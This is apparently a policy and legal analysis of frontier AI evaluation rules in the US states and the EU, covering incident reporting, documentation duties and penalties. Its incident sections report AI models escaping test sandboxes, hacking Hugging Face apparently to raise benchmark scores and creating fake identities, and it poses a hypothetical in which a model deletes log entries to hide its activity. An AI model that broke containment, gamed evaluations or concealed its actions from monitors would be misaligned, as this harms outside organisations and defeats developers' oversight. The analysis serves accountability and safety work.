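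CAISI works through voluntary agreements, including those it signed with three companies in 2026. The agreements give it access to models but no power to stop a release. It tested GPT-5's cyber, biological and chemical capabilities and its safeguards.

*Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) reports that the White House issued the executive order "Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security" at the start of June 2026. The National Security Agency's knowledge of real cyberattacks could make the order's voluntary reviews more realistic than a company's own tests. But developers can't tell in advance which models the agency's director will select, so they will find it hard to leave time for a review in their release schedules.

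An evaluation team should plan for a government review without relying on it. A classified result might be of little use in the company's model report for the EU, because the company may not be allowed to share the evidence.

**The AI Office.** Under Article 92 of the AI Act, the AI Office can evaluate a model when the information it has requested is not enough to judge compliance, or to investigate systemic risk across the EU, particularly after an alert from the Act's scientific panel. It can demand access to the model, and the Commission can appoint independent experts to test it. The European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026) for the July workshop distinguishes these experts from the evaluators that developers hire, so the planned scoring system wouldn't automatically apply to them.

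This is the only one of the four arrangements that a developer can't lawfully refuse. It is also the least likely to provide a routine check before release, because the AI Office needs a reason to open an evaluation and normally asks for documents first. The formal information requests it sent in August 2026 could lead to an evaluation if the answers leave important questions open. If the developer has archived what it needs to reproduce its tests, the AI Office could check the original results as well as run new tests.

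## Incidents during testing and the deadlines for reporting them

A cyber evaluation can cause harm because evaluators give a capable model hacking tools, switch off its refusals and have it attack practice systems. In 2026, models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google reached real companies' systems during such tests. Developers already have to report serious incidents to the authorities, but most of these breaches probably didn't meet state laws' definitions of one.

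### How models reached real systems

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing models on ExploitGym, a benchmark that measures how well a model can exploit software flaws. The models included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model, according to OpenAI's statement in Common Dreams' *Calls for Guardrails Grow as OpenAI Discloses 'Unprecedented' Autonomous Cyber Attack*. The models got onto the internet through a previously unknown flaw in their test environment, then broke into Hugging Face, apparently to find information that would raise their scores. Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 actions from the attack, according to Hardwareluxx's German news report *Hugging-Face-Hack*.

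Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion, and disclosed it the week before OpenAI announced that its models were responsible. OpenAI's monitoring apparently either missed the attack or did not lead anyone to stop it.

Anthropic then checked more than 140,000 of its own evaluation runs and found three incidents in which Claude models had entered outside organisations' systems. A misconfiguration had given supposedly isolated test environments internet access, according to Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026). Hardwareluxx adds that the models exploited ordinary security weaknesses, not newly discovered flaws.

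Reading a sample of logs would probably not have found these breaches. If each breach occurred in a single run, staff who read a random 1% of the logs would have had only about a 3% chance of seeing any of the three. A team therefore needs automatic alerts whenever a model connects to something outside its test environment.

Outside testers had similar problems. Google's Gemini hacked three companies while an outside laboratory was testing it, according to *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026). Google told the public nearly two months later, only after a newspaper asked for comment. In August, the UK AI Security Institute disclosed breaches during its own evaluations of GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Mythos 5. One agent had created fake online identities to get into secure systems, according to *OpenAI, Anthropic AI agents implicated in new security breaches* (Cai). A developer therefore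 can't assume that an expert tester's environment is more secure than its own.

Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute objects to calling OpenAI's models "rogue", because OpenAI had directed them to do a hacking task. She points instead to faulty reward functions and the limits of sandboxing (running software in a closed environment). She has a point that OpenAI gave the models their goal, but it had not asked them to attack Hugging Face. The company needed better containment whichever description is right.

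In response, Anthropic paused external cyber evaluations, and OpenAI tightened its isolation and monitoring during the training pause described earlier.

### What the rules require for containment

The state laws, the AI Act and the Code set no detailed standard for preventing a cyber test from reaching other companies' systems. California requires large developers to describe in their frameworks how they protect unreleased model weights from unauthorised transfer. Under the Code, a signatory's security goal must cover insider threats, which include a model copying its own weights out of the company, according to METR. Signatories will probably isolate their models to meet that goal, but a model with an internet connection can attack another company while its weights stay on the developer's servers.

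More general duties partly fill the gap. State law requires a large developer that promises isolated testing in its framework to keep that promise, and a signatory of the Code would struggle to show that a model's risks were acceptable if its test environments leaked.

Two days before the EU's enforcement powers began, senior Commission officials said developers should have tools to monitor their systems for security risks, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *EU Says Necessary to Monitor High Risk AI Systems*. OpenAI wants California to require developers to monitor frontier models during training and evaluation, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. They would have to look for conduct that could get past a third party's security controls and compromise its confidential information. This requirement would cover the Hugging Face breach, although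 monitoring alone doesn't keep a model inside its environment.

In November, California published recommendations that include "verified risk-containment protocols", meant to let a company shut down its models if needed, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). A shutdown could limit the damage from an escape but wouldn't prevent one. The legislature has not yet acted on the proposal.

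California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, has sued OpenAI for failing to secure and monitor its tests. He relies on public nuisance and unfair competition law, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026) reports that if he wins, the court could force OpenAI to adopt monitoring systems and secure test environments. OpenAI objects that the suit singles it out over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified.

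Until a rule exists, an evaluation team has to set its own standard. The team should check before each run that the environment has no route to the internet, and have someone on duty who can stop the run. Contracts with outside testers should require the same precautions and require testers to tell the developer about a breach immediately.

### What counts as a reportable incident

SB 53 requires developers to report a "critical safety incident". The definition, as set out by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025), covers four kinds of event:

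- Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, changes them or takes them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- Loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury.
- A frontier model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

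Deception is the only type of incident that can be reportable before anyone suffers harm, and it doesn't count during an evaluation designed to elicit it. That exclusion makes sense because a developer might otherwise have to report every test that succeeded in eliciting deception. According to the committee's analysis, lawmakers limited some of the other categories to incidents that cause harm as one of several changes to address opposition to the bill.

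New York and Illinois use essentially the same definition, according to Fischer and Presta.

The EU's definition is broader in some respects. Under the AI Act, a serious incident is one that directly or indirectly leads to any of the following, according to DLA Piper (2025):

- death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of legal obligations that protect fundamental rights
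- serious harm to property or the environment.

The Code adds a deadline for serious cybersecurity breaches, which the Act's definition doesn't mention.

| Rule | What happened | Deadline | Who receives the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Critical safety incident | 15 days | California Office of Emergency Services |
| RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | Critical safety incident | 72 hours | New York Department of Financial Services |
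| SB 315, from 1 January 2027 | Critical safety incident | 72 hours | Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security, and the Attorney General |
| All three state laws | Critical safety incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours | An appropriate authority, such as a law enforcement or public safety agency |
| The Code | Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | AI Office |
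| The Code | Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of model weights | 5 days | AI Office |
| The Code | Death of a person | 10 days | AI Office |
| The Code | Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days | AI Office |
| The Code, follow-up | Incident still unresolved | At least every four weeks | AI Office |
| The Code, follow-up | Incident resolved | Final report within 60 days | AI Office |

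California's 15-day deadline runs from when the developer discovers the incident. New York's 72-hour deadline starts when the developer determines that an incident occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe that one did, according to National Law Review. A developer in New York can't delay the deadline by waiting for its investigation to finish.

All of these deadlines share the weakness that a developer can't report what it hasn't noticed, so a company with poor monitoring may get more time than a careful one. The developer may also learn late of a breach at an outside laboratory, and the state duty to report falls on the developer, not the laboratory.

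### A breach in which nobody is hurt

Suppose a large developer that has signed the Code tests an unreleased model's hacking skills. A configuration mistake gives the model internet access, and it enters an outside company's server and reads some business files. It damages nothing, and no one is hurt. The developer's staff discover the breach at 9 a.m. on Monday 1 March 2027.

The breach probably isn't a critical safety incident in California. The model's weights haven't moved, nobody has died or been injured, and the loss of a few files is far from a catastrophe. If the model simply used the open connection, it also hasn't deceived its developer. California's 15-day deadline doesn't start, and neither do the 72-hour deadlines in New York and Illinois.

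Suppose staff also notice strange gaps in the monitoring logs, and on Wednesday they confirm that the model deleted entries to hide its connection. Lawyers could then disagree on three points.

The first question is whether the evaluation was "designed to elicit this behavior". The developer could argue that a hacking test encourages a model to hide its activity. A regulator could reply that the test was meant to elicit attacks on a practice network, but the model deceived the company running the test. The regulator has the better argument unless the model was instructed to evade the developer's own monitors.

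They could also disagree about whether the deception shows "materially increased catastrophic risk". The developer might point out that the server was poorly protected and that the model gained little. But the model attacked a real company without human direction and hid the evidence, which is close to the autonomous cyberattacks in the law's definition of catastrophic risk. A developer that had previously reported no such behaviour would find it especially hard to argue that nothing had changed.

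The deadlines depend on when each reporting period began. If Monday's gaps were enough to support a reasonable belief that an incident had occurred, New York's deadline is 9 a.m. on Thursday 4 March. If the developer discovered the incident only when it confirmed the deletion on Wednesday, California's deadline is 18 March. The New York report could therefore be due two weeks before the California one.

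The 24-hour duty wouldn't apply to stolen business files. It might not apply even if the model had entered a hospital's medication system and put patients in immediate danger, which seems a poor result for a rule meant to prevent deaths. The bill requires the event to be a critical safety incident first, and an intrusion that hasn't yet hurt anyone qualifies only if the model also deceived its developer.

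In the EU, the five-day deadline would fall on Saturday 6 March if the breach counts as serious. Reporting would be safer than arguing that reading a few files isn't serious, because an autonomous attack on another company is a warning even when the damage is small. If the developer reports on 6 March and resolves the incident on 30 April, it must submit an intermediate report by 3 April and a final one by 29 June. According to METR, the reports must include a root cause analysis, the chain of events and corrective measures.

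A developer that hasn't signed the Code has a stronger case for not reporting. Article 55 requires it to report serious incidents "without undue delay", but reading business files may not count as any of the Act's four kinds of harm. If the files contained personal data, the breach might infringe obligations that protect fundamental rights. Fischer and Presta note that Commission guidelines count cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents, but those guidelines aren't binding.

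The AI Act's research exclusion may also cover such a test. According to Hardwareluxx, specialists therefore doubt that the Act applies to the 2026 breaches, although the exclusion doesn't extend to tests in real-world conditions. A Commission official reportedly argued that the Act can apply if a model breaks out of its test environment and affects the EU market. The official's reading is more sensible, since an outside company suffers the same damage whether or not the model is on sale, but the exclusion's wording gives developers a serious argument that the Act doesn't apply.

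Experts also disagree about whether OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face breach. Fischer and Presta consider it unclear. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argue that the breach was reportable but that future incidents may not be. OpenAI did report it to the AI Office, which found the information insufficient and asked for more. By October the EU was investigating both OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026).

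Outsiders often can't tell whether a company met a deadline. In one case, researchers attributed 14,666 edits on a German wiki to 3,103 agents that identified themselves as OpenAI systems. The Commission confirmed that OpenAI had sent an incident report but declined to say when it arrived, according to ABC Color's *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI* (2026).

### Should companies have to report more?

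According to Fischer and Presta, no breakout had clearly met the state definition by the end of November 2026. Yet Ziosi and colleagues write in their Carnegie report that SB 53 is meant to generate evidence about AI risks to inform later policy. They describe unauthorised access to external databases as a documented concern and expect such incidents to become more frequent. They conclude that California will need to ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents. This is persuasive because officials can learn more from several harmless escapes than from waiting for a catastrophe.

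The state definitions mostly cover tangible harms from deployed systems and leave out near misses, a gap that *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (2024) had already observed in existing databases.

In September, Governor Newsom asked for ways to extend reporting to "a range of loss-of-control incidents", according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). The November recommendations would cover more incidents and shorten California's deadline from 15 days to 48 hours, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026).

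*Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) calls for independent reporting that also covers smaller open models. It cites University of Toronto researchers who showed that publicly available models could power a worm, a program that spreads itself between computers. The developer of an open model may never learn of such an attack, so victims and researchers would have to report it. California already lets the public submit reports, but the Office of Emergency Services doesn't have to review them.

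One objection is that companies would spend too much time on paperwork, especially when they must report the same event under several laws. A&O Shearman's *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents* describes efforts to limit overlapping duties and "reporting fatigue" for the Act's high-risk systems, a separate category from general-purpose models. Bonta refers to 80 known incidents. If companies had to report each one to three states and the EU, they would file 320 initial reports.

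That is manageable for large developers, and California's form requires little more than the date, a short description, why the incident qualifies, and whether it involved internal use. The Code's root cause analyses take much more work. A wider rule should therefore require a short notice about every escape but a full investigation only of the serious ones. Smaller frontier developers would benefit most from that limit, since the state reporting duty applies to them too.

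Confidentiality is a better reason for caution. An incident report may describe a weakness that other attackers could use, or reveal how a company trains its models. However, SB 53 exempts these reports from public records requests, and the state publishes only anonymised, aggregated information. Confidentiality is therefore a much stronger objection to publishing every report than to sending more of them to the government. Because the law covers so few developers, even anonymised information may identify a company, so officials would need to be careful about the details they include.

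A short deadline also means early reports will contain mistakes. New York and California both allow amended reports, and the Commission does not treat a report as an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. OpenAI's handling of a breach of Australia's Medicare statistics portal shows the problem with waiting for certainty. OpenAI took a month to tell the Australian government, and did so by emailing a general public inbox. It later apologised and acknowledged that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner.

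The Australian case also points to a gap that a shorter deadline for reporting to California wouldn't close. The recipients in the table are all public authorities, so an organisation that a model has broken into may find out only through other laws or the developer's goodwill. It should be told first, because it can change its passwords and check what the model took.

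## What must be written down, published and filed

A large developer has to document its evaluations even if nothing goes wrong in them. California and New York require it to publish its testing method and a summary of the results, and to send the state regular summaries of the risks from internal use. Signatories of the Code must give the EU's AI Office a far more detailed account, but they may not have to publish much of it.

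| Document | Evaluation details | Who reads it | What the developer may leave out | Records to keep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State safety framework | How the developer sets thresholds, assesses models and uses third parties | The public | Details that would harm trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security | The unredacted information, for five years |
| State transparency report | Summaries of risk assessments, their results and third-party involvement | The public | As above | As above |
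| State summary of internal-use risk | A summary of any assessments | State officials | Not applicable, since there is no public version | New York sets no period |
| EU safety framework | Trigger points, risk tiers and forecasts | AI Office; the public may get a summary | Nothing | The Code sets no separate period |
| EU model report | Methods, scoring, elicitation, results and samples | AI Office; the public may get a summary | Only what national security law requires | A detailed description of the evaluations and results, for ten years after release |

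### The published framework

The New York State Senate's *Transparency requirements* (2026) lists the same topics for the framework as California does. The right-hand column below suggests what an evaluation team could contribute to each.

| Required topic | What the evaluation team could supply |
|---|---|
| National and international standards, and best practice | The testing guidance it follows |
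| Capability thresholds | Each threshold, and the tests that show whether a model has crossed it |
| Mitigations | The safeguards that each result would trigger |
| Review before release or extensive internal use | The deadline for results, and who reviews them |
| Third-party assessment | The tests that outsiders run, and their access |
| Updates to the framework | The changes to a model that call for new tests |
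| Security of unreleased weights | Rules for handling test versions without refusals |
| Critical safety incidents | Alerts and contacts for use during tests |
| Internal governance | Who can overrule the evaluators |
| Risk from internal use | Tests of whether a model evades oversight |

Lawyers and researchers disagree about whether New York requires more detail than California. Morrison Foerster calls the two frameworks identical. Gluck thinks New York's use of "handles" where California uses "approaches" may make no practical difference. METR concludes that New York requires a more detailed framework, which is the better reading because New York also requires the description to be "in detail", and a court would probably give those words some effect.

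Suppose a developer promises in its framework to "assess cyber risk with benchmarks and expert review before major releases". That describes an approach, so it might be enough for California. For New York, the developer should also describe what the benchmarks measure, what score triggers further review, and who makes the final decision. A company will probably publish one framework for both states, so it should meet New York's standard.

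New York is also arranging for specialists to read the frameworks, since they are more likely than ordinary readers to notice a weak testing method. The Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT), part of the state's Department of Financial Services, oversees the law. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*, DIGIT will review frameworks with a new research centre at Binghamton University, which will also evaluate advanced AI systems independently. But the Act's transparency and reporting provisions don't give the centre access to unreleased models, so it may have to work mainly from what developers publish or volunteer.

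### The transparency report

Every frontier developer must publish a basic transparency report by the time it releases a new or substantially modified model. The report gives the developer's website, a way to contact the developer, the model's release date, the languages and types of output it supports, its intended uses, and any general restrictions on its use.

A large developer must add summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results, the extent of third-party involvement, and any other steps it took under its framework. Neither state sets a length for these summaries. A developer could write that it tested the model for biological risk, that the model did not cross the threshold, and that one outside evaluator took part. If true and not misleading, that statement would arguably cover the first three items for that risk, but an outsider would not learn how hard the evaluators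 tried or how close the model came to the threshold.

California also encourages, but doesn't require, developers to match or exceed industry best practice in what they disclose. New York's law leaves out this encouragement, according to Gluck.

New York originally planned to require much better records. The earlier text, reproduced by Counsel Stack, would have required large developers to record their specific tests and results in enough detail "for third parties to replicate the testing procedure", and to keep those records for as long as the model was in use, plus five years. The March 2026 amendment repealed that version.

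The five-year rule that replaced it covers only information the developer has redacted from a published document. A developer that publishes a short report with no redactions could delete its test logs a year later without breaking that rule. This would be unwise, because the logs are its best defence against accusations of misleading the public. The loss of the replication requirement is the most damaging change for anyone who wants to check an evaluation.

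### Summaries of risk from internal use

A model that a company uses only internally doesn't need a transparency report. Instead, large developers send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. In California the summary goes to the Office of Emergency Services every three months, unless the developer arranges another reasonable schedule.

New York has the same default interval, and New York State Senate's *Reporting* (2026) allows a different schedule if DIGIT agrees. According to the National Law Review, Department of Financial Services guidance makes each summary due within 30 days of the end of a calendar quarter, so the summary for January to March 2027 is due by 30 April. Whether a developer must also file one in January for the last quarter of 2026, before the law took effect, is less clear, and the National Law Review advises developers to confirm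 which period applies.

Under both laws, these summaries go to the state, although Gluck at one point describes them as part of the public transparency report. New York exempts them from public records requests, but the exemption cites the section on frameworks instead of the one that requires the summaries, which looks like a drafting error. A separate provision requires DIGIT to restrict access to them anyway. DIGIT may share them with other government bodies and must consider sending them to the Attorney General.

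If OpenAI uses GPT-6.1 Astra internally while holding back its release, these summaries may be the only regular state filings that cover the model. They may also arrive late. A company that assesses a model on 4 January and starts using it heavily the next day has until 30 April to report this to New York. By then the model could have written much of the company's code. A large developer should send a summary soon after it approves extensive internal use, even though neither state requires this.

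The word "any" creates another weakness, because a developer that made no assessment during the quarter has nothing to summarise. Its framework has to describe how it assesses internal risk, so an evaluation team should make sure the framework also commits the developer to regular assessments.

### Registering in New York

New York opened its filing portal on 10 November 2026, according to Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026). Large developers must register by 1 January 2027. After that date they may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement, as set out in the New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026).

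The statement lists the company's names and addresses, its main owners and three contacts, but no test results. A private company must name everyone who owns at least 5% of it or did in the past five years. The developer must also pay a share of the cost of running the programme.

The developer renews the statement every two years, or sooner if ownership of the model changes or other information changes materially. A private developer that sells 6% of its shares to a new investor would probably need to file again, so whoever manages the filing has to know about funding rounds as well as model releases. Illinois requires a similar statement from 1 January 2027 but, according to METR, developers must renew it every year.

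### What the AI Office receives

Under the European Commission's Code, a signatory gives the AI Office its full safety framework within five business days of approving it. The framework must explain when the company runs lighter tests, what its risk tiers are, what safeguards each tier requires, and when the company expects to reach the next tier.

At least once a year after release, the signatory must assess whether its framework is still adequate and whether the company has followed it. The assessment covers any failures to follow the framework and the reasons for them. An evaluation team that skipped a promised test to meet a launch date would have to explain that in the assessment. California and New York require large developers to review the framework itself every year, but neither state requires a comparable review of whether they followed it.

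The model report contains most of the detail about individual evaluations, including:

- how evaluators ran each test, what tasks it involved and how they scored it
- how they elicited the model's abilities
- how scores compare across versions of the model and test settings, and with human scores where available
- what access and resources the internal and external evaluators had
- any available reports from external evaluators, and why the company chose those evaluators.

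The signatory must also compare the risk from the fully elicited model with the risk once safeguards are in place. In the earlier cyber example, 400 criminal groups had access and the filters stopped 85% of them, leaving expected damage of €24 million a year. Without the filters, all 400 groups would get help and the expected damage would be €160 million a year. The two figures would show the AI Office how heavily the release depends on the filters.

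The report must also describe the foreseeable conditions in which the company's case for accepting the risk would fail. In the same example, the developer's limit was €50 million, so its case would fail if the filters stopped fewer than about 69% of the groups. The developer can monitor that percentage after release.

The report covers much more than the evaluators' tests. The signatory has to describe how it uses the model to develop, oversee or evaluate other models, and how it plans to develop the model further over the next six months. It must also report discoveries that could change the wider risk, such as a new training technique or model reasoning that has become harder for people to read.

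The AI Office can also ask for a more detailed description of the evaluations, which the signatory must keep for at least ten years after release. The team should archive the code and settings as well as the results, because scores alone would be little help to someone trying to reproduce a test years later.

A signatory publishes summaries of its framework and model report only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or mitigate systemic risk. The EU gets much better evidence than US states do, but the public may see less of it. Europeans may learn more about a model from the report its developer publishes for California.

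### Comparing a system card with the legal lists

California and New York both let a developer include the transparency report in a system card, the technical document a company publishes with a new model. OpenAI's disclosures for GPT-5, released in August 2025, show how the same material can satisfy one list but not the other. They came out before California's law took effect, but they are a useful example because the Future of Life Institute compared them with the Code's standards that November.

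| What OpenAI disclosed | State transparency report | EU model report |
|---|---|---|
| Nine outside testers, covering biology, hacking, deception and automated research | Meets the requirement on third-party involvement | Must also cover the testers' access and resources, and why OpenAI chose them |
| Up to 12 attempts at cyber tasks | Not required | Useful, but the report should specify the number for each test |
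| Use of tools | Not required | Should specify which tools each test used |
| Custom training and prompting, without saying which tests used them | Not required | Too vague |

The last row matters most. If OpenAI used custom training in its hacking tests but not in its biology tests, the biology scores could be well below what a determined user could achieve, and a reader would have no way to tell. OpenAI could leave this unexplained in California as long as its summary wasn't misleading, but the Code requires the company to describe how it elicited the model in every relevant evaluation.

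State law allows results to be equally brief. Anthropic's conclusion that Claude Opus 5.5 reached CB-1 but not CB-2 would probably count as a summary of its results on biological and chemical weapons. The EU would also require the company to justify the safety margin behind the CB-2 finding, the part an outside expert would most want to examine.

### A calendar for a release on 1 March 2027

Suppose a large developer that has signed the Code plans to release a new model in the EU, California and New York on Monday 1 March 2027. Counting back from that date, it would give external evaluators access on 1 February, confirm its EU framework by 15 February and have both reports ready by 1 March. The next external assessment would follow by 1 September.

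The plan leaves too little time for the outside evaluation. If the evaluators start on 1 February and take twenty business days, they will finish on Friday 26 February, leaving one weekend to fix any problems, decide on the release and finish the model report. If they take the US federal holiday on 15 February, they will finish on the release date. Starting on 11 January would be much safer. Even with the federal holiday on 18 January, the evaluators would finish on 8 February, three weeks before the release.

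The framework date is also probably wrong. It is set two weeks before the release, but the Code's other deadline, four weeks after the Article 52 notification, falls much earlier here. If the developer reserved the chips for the full training run on 5 October 2026, it had to notify the Commission by 19 October and confirm the framework by 16 November. The February date matters mainly for later changes.

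| Date | What the developer does | Status |
|---|---|---|
| 5 October 2026 | Commits to a training run above 10^25 FLOP | Starts the Article 52 deadline |
| 19 October | Notifies the Commission | Latest date |
| 16 November | Confirms its EU framework | Latest date, if it notified on 19 October |
| 23 November | Gives the AI Office the framework | Latest date, if it confirmed on 16 November |
| 1 January 2027 | Registers in New York and has a published framework that meets the state's rules | Latest date |
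| 11 January | Gives external evaluators access | Recommended |
| 8 February | Receives their results | Recommended |
| 15 February | Confirms any late changes to the EU framework | Safest reading of the Code |
| 22 February | Sends those changes to the AI Office | Latest date, if it confirmed them on 15 February |
| 1 March | Releases the model, publishes the transparency report and gives the AI Office the model report | Latest date for both reports |
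| 30 April | Sends New York its first-quarter summary of internal-use risk | Latest date under the current guidance |
| 12 July | Starts the next external evaluation | Recommended |
| 1 September | Gives the AI Office an updated model report | Latest date, unless an exception applies |
| 1 March 2028 | Assesses its EU framework | Latest date |

California's summary of internal-use risk isn't in the table because its date depends on when the developer last filed. To prepare both summaries together, the developer could ask the Office of Emergency Services to accept New York's dates.

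A late change to the framework may not become public until after the model is released. Suppose the outside results on 8 February persuade the company to redefine a cyber tier. It has one week to approve the change if it wants to keep two full weeks before the 1 March release. If it makes the same material change to its published US framework on 15 February, it has until 17 March to publish the new version and its reasons. The public could therefore get the model 16 days before learning that the company had changed the rules for releasing it. The company should publish the change with the transparency report.

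The AI Office may let a signatory deliver the full model report up to 15 business days late, which here means by 22 March. To qualify, the signatory must be acting in good faith in the AI Office's view and must immediately provide an interim report justifying its decision to release the model. The extension applies only to the report, so the signatory must still complete the assessment before release.

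The Code's six-month interval applies to the updated model report, although METR describes it as applying to external evaluation. The report has to reflect a full assessment, but a signatory can reuse earlier work that still applies. A signatory could therefore argue that a good outside evaluation from February is still valid in August. That argument would be weak if the model had gained new tools or testing methods had improved. Starting a new evaluation on 12 July would give evaluators until 6 August and leave more than three weeks to update the report.

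### How much detail is safe to publish

Outsiders need detail to judge whether a test was any good, but some of that detail could help people misuse the model. A description of a successful attack on a safety filter is the clearest example. Even a score can help criminals, who may learn from it which model is best at hacking or which kind of weapon a model's safeguards handle worst.

Published tests can also end up in training data. A later model might then memorise the answers, or learn what a test looks like and behave better when it recognises one. Developers can mark a test file with a canary string, distinctive text that lets other companies identify the file and exclude it from training. The Code mentions respecting these strings as one way to keep tests valid. But a canary string only works if every company filters for it, and someone who copies the questions to another website may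 leave it out.

Companies can still safely publish most of what an outsider needs. In the earlier example of a filter that failed against a single trick, the company could publish the success rate and how long the trick took to find and fix, while keeping the trick private. For a biology test, it could publish the number of questions, the error range, the number of attempts and the gain from each round of elicitation without revealing the questions.

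State law lets a developer redact more than this. The developer must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it can without revealing that information. Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act* quotes a commentator, Agarwal, who expects developers to redact their frameworks more heavily than their transparency reports, because frameworks cover more risk assessment and cybersecurity.

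Heavy redaction of frameworks would be a serious problem because state law makes the promises in them binding. If a company hides both the name of a test and the score that triggers new safeguards, outsiders can't tell whether it kept its promise. A company may have a good reason to hide a test's questions, but it will rarely have one to hide the number of attempts or who reviews the result.

The Code gives the AI Office nearly everything and the public a summary. This is better for checking individual claims, provided the AI Office has enough expert staff to read the reports. It also puts descriptions of many leading models' weaknesses in one place, which would be an attractive target for spies, so the AI Office needs strong security of its own.

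The Code also lets outside evaluators publish what they find after a model's release. Signatories must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to their most capable released models, including versions with the fewest safeguards, unless a model is similarly safe to, or safer than, one the signatory has already assessed. They must publish the criteria for choosing these evaluators and may not retaliate against those who follow the rules. A signatory's disclosure policy can delay publication of a finding by no more than 30 business days, except in rare cases, such as when publication would materially increase systemic risk. The delay usually gives the company time to fix a flaw before attackers read about it, and the limit keeps the company from suppressing the finding.

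## Audits, penalties and the first enforcement steps

California can fine a large developer for not following its own safety framework, and New York and Illinois will soon be able to do the same. But people outside the company may be unable to detect a skipped test or a missing safeguard, so officials depend on auditors, document requests, and staff who report problems.

### How a company's promise becomes enforceable

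The penalty clause in the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) covers four failures by a large developer:

- failing to publish a required document, or to send it to the state
- making a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk or its framework
- failing to report a critical safety incident
- failing to comply with its own framework.

The last of these makes a voluntary promise legally binding. Only the Attorney General can sue for the penalty, but a campaign group that spots a broken promise can publicise it or complain to the state.

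SB 53's penalty clause doesn't mention smaller frontier developers, so the law sets no fine for them if they make a misleading statement or fail to report an incident.

SB 53 excuses a false statement if the developer made it in good faith and it was reasonable in the circumstances, but it has no such exception for a developer that fails to follow its own framework. Suppose a company's framework promises that three outside biologists will review its tests for biological weapons risks. One drops out, but because of a clerical error the company reports that all three took part. The company might escape a fine for the false report, but it could still be fined for breaking its promise about the review, with the amount depending on how serious the violation was.

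| Law | Maximum fine | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | $1 million per violation | Attorney General |
| RAISE Act (New York), from 2027 | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one | Attorney General |
| SB 315 (Illinois), from 2027 | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one | Attorney General |
| AI Act (EU) | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | European Commission |

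The state fines are small relative to the revenue of the companies they apply to. A developer with $20 billion in annual revenue takes in $1 million about every 26 minutes. Its maximum EU fine would be the equivalent of $600 million.

The size of a penalty depends heavily on how a court counts violations. If a company releases a model without a promised safeguard and adds it 60 days later, a court could count one violation or 60. California's maximum penalty would be $1 million for one violation and $60 million for 60, and SB 53 doesn't specify how to count them.

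### Do fines for broken promises reward modest ones?

Fines for broken promises give developers a reason to promise less and to word their promises vaguely. A developer that promises ten attempts at each hacking task in its framework commits a violation if it runs only three, but three might be enough if it promised "appropriate cyber testing". Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, quotes Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, on how little SB 53 demands: "adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice and communicate honestly about it".

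One reply is that companies care about their reputation. A $1 million fine is unlikely to make a company worth billions rewrite its safety policy, but a public lawsuit over a broken safety promise could worry its customers and investors. This reply works best for promises a company has already made, because a company that never promised an uplift study, for example, has no such promise to break or withdraw.

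Another reply is that SB 53 requires developers to address capability thresholds, although it sets no standard for the quality of the thresholds or tests.

The EU does set such a standard. A developer that sells in Europe has to defend its tests as state of the art, even if it has promised little. This is the most convincing reply, but California gains nothing more to enforce unless the company makes the same commitments in its Californian framework, which a cautious lawyer might advise against.

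Companies' policy revisions since SB 53 took effect are mixed evidence on whether fines discourage ambitious promises. Anthropic dropped its unconditional pause pledge less than eight weeks after the law took effect, which fits the argument that they do. But Anthropic said its reason was competition, and Google DeepMind and OpenAI both published additional risk levels in spring 2026. The companies had many reasons to revise their policies, so the changes can't show how much the threat of fines mattered.

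SB 53 also doesn't specify which version of a safety framework binds a developer during the 30 days it has to publish a material change. A company accused of skipping a test could claim that it had already dropped its promise to run it. An evaluation team should therefore keep a dated record of which version applied to each test.

### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

The Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 in February 2026, within days of GPT-5.3-Codex's release. The Midas Project said the model's High rating for cybersecurity should have triggered safeguards against misalignment, such as a model deceiving its developers or sabotaging safety research, and that OpenAI appeared to have released it without them.

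OpenAI denied breaking the law. It said its framework requires these safeguards only when high cyber capability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. OpenAI conceded the framework's wording was ambiguous and said it had clarified its intent in the model's safety report. Its tests and its Safety Advisory Group had found no long-range autonomy.

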